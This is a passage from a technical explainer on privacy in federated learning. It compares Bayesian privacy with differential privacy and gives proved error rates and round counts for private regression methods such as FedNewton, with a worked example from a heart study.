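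A worst-case version of the measure is much closer to differential privacy. Zhang, Fei and Chen (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay between Local Differential Privacy, Average Bayesian Privacy*, define maximum Bayesian privacy as the largest change that a protected message can make to the log-probability of any dataset. If all datasets are equally likely beforehand, local differential privacy with parameter ξ limits this change to ξ. Conversely, a limit of ξ guarantees local differential privacy with parameter 2ξ. They also show that a small maximum implies a small average. However, the no-free-lunch theorems use the average, and a bound on the average does not guarantee differential privacy for any ε.

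The measure doesn't reliably predict attack success either. In the proof, the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence and interprets a protected message with the same probabilities it would use for an unprotected one. A client that only reversed the order of its message's coordinates could count as having distorted the message completely, although a server that knew about the reversal could undo it at once.

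Later work by some of the same researchers uses the framework in two ways. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-learning Framework for Tuning Parameters of Protection Mechanisms*, treat the three costs as quantities to balance when choosing the strength of a defence. *Deciphering the Interplay between Attack and Protection Complexity in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) brings in differential privacy directly. Its lower bound on distortion rests on a term of order

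min(1, d/(n·min(ε, ε²)))

for d coordinates and n clients. This has the same form as the error under local privacy when clients can send unlimited bits, and unlike C₁ it shrinks as more clients join.

### Exact rates for simpler models

For a specific model, researchers can calculate the price of privacy instead of only showing that there is one. Qi, Wang and Wang did this for linear regression in *Privacy Protection and Statistical Efficiency Trade-Off for Federated Learning*, published in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*. Their clients take part in T rounds of gradient descent with step size η and add Gaussian noise to every gradient. With N records in total, n per client on average and d coefficients, ordinary regression on the pooled data has a squared error of order d/N. The noise adds an error of order

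(d/N) · (ηT/n) · ln(1/δ)/ε².

Halving ε quadruples the added error. Having more records per client reduces the added error, both in absolute terms and relative to the error that regression has anyway. If ηT grows faster than ln N but more slowly than n, the private estimate eventually becomes as accurate as the ordinary one.

Qi and colleagues then improve the method by averaging the coefficients from all rounds instead of keeping only the last ones. This removes the factor T from the added error, but ηT now has to grow faster than √N because the average includes the inaccurate early rounds. Suppose 100 clients hold 1,000 records each, with η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Leaving out constant factors, 5,000 rounds of the basic method add about 58% to the squared error. At the same level of privacy, the averaged method adds about 0.01%, but their suggested rule for choosing T gives about 140,000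 rounds, which requires much more communication.

Other methods need far fewer rounds. Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, studied a broader class of models with a single, clearly defined optimum, including many forms of regression. They protect individual records even from the server, using Gaussian differential privacy with a parameter μ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 1 corresponds to μ = 0.27. For m clients with equal numbers of records, they prove that the best achievable squared error is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

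d/N + m·d²/(N²μ²).

The first term is the ordinary statistical error and the second is the price of privacy. They compare four methods.

| Method | Rounds | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one step per round | At least order log N | Near the optimum |
| FedHybrid, which starts from one round of federated averaging | At least order log m | Near the optimum |
| Federated averaging | 1 | Too high when there are many clients |
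| FedNewton | 2 | Near the optimum if m is well below N^(2/3) |

In FedNewton, after federated averaging, each client takes one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the error function to jump towards the minimum. With N = 1,000,000 records, the limit of N^(2/3) is 10,000 clients, while federated averaging falls behind when there are well over 1,000 clients. Within its assumptions, FedNewton has a proved privacy guarantee and nearly the best possible accuracy, and it needs only two rounds of communication, so it is good on all three measures by practical standards.

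The assumptions exclude most neural networks and require all clients to draw their data from the same distribution. For image networks, Auddy and colleagues apply the Newton step only to the last layer, because applying it to all the weights may be unstable.

Privacy adds an error of about d/(nμ²) times the ordinary error, again without logarithmic factors. The Swedish heart study had a regression with 11 parameters and an average of about 165,000 people per site. At ε = 1 for individual people, the formula gives an increase in error of only 0.1%, or about 4% with the largest logarithmic factor the theory allows. The constants could make the increase larger, and accurate coefficients do not guarantee that the model finds more patients. Still, the heavy losses in that study probably came more from how the sites added noise than from any unavoidable conflict. With a million parameters and the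 same data, the error added by privacy would be over 80 times the ordinary error.
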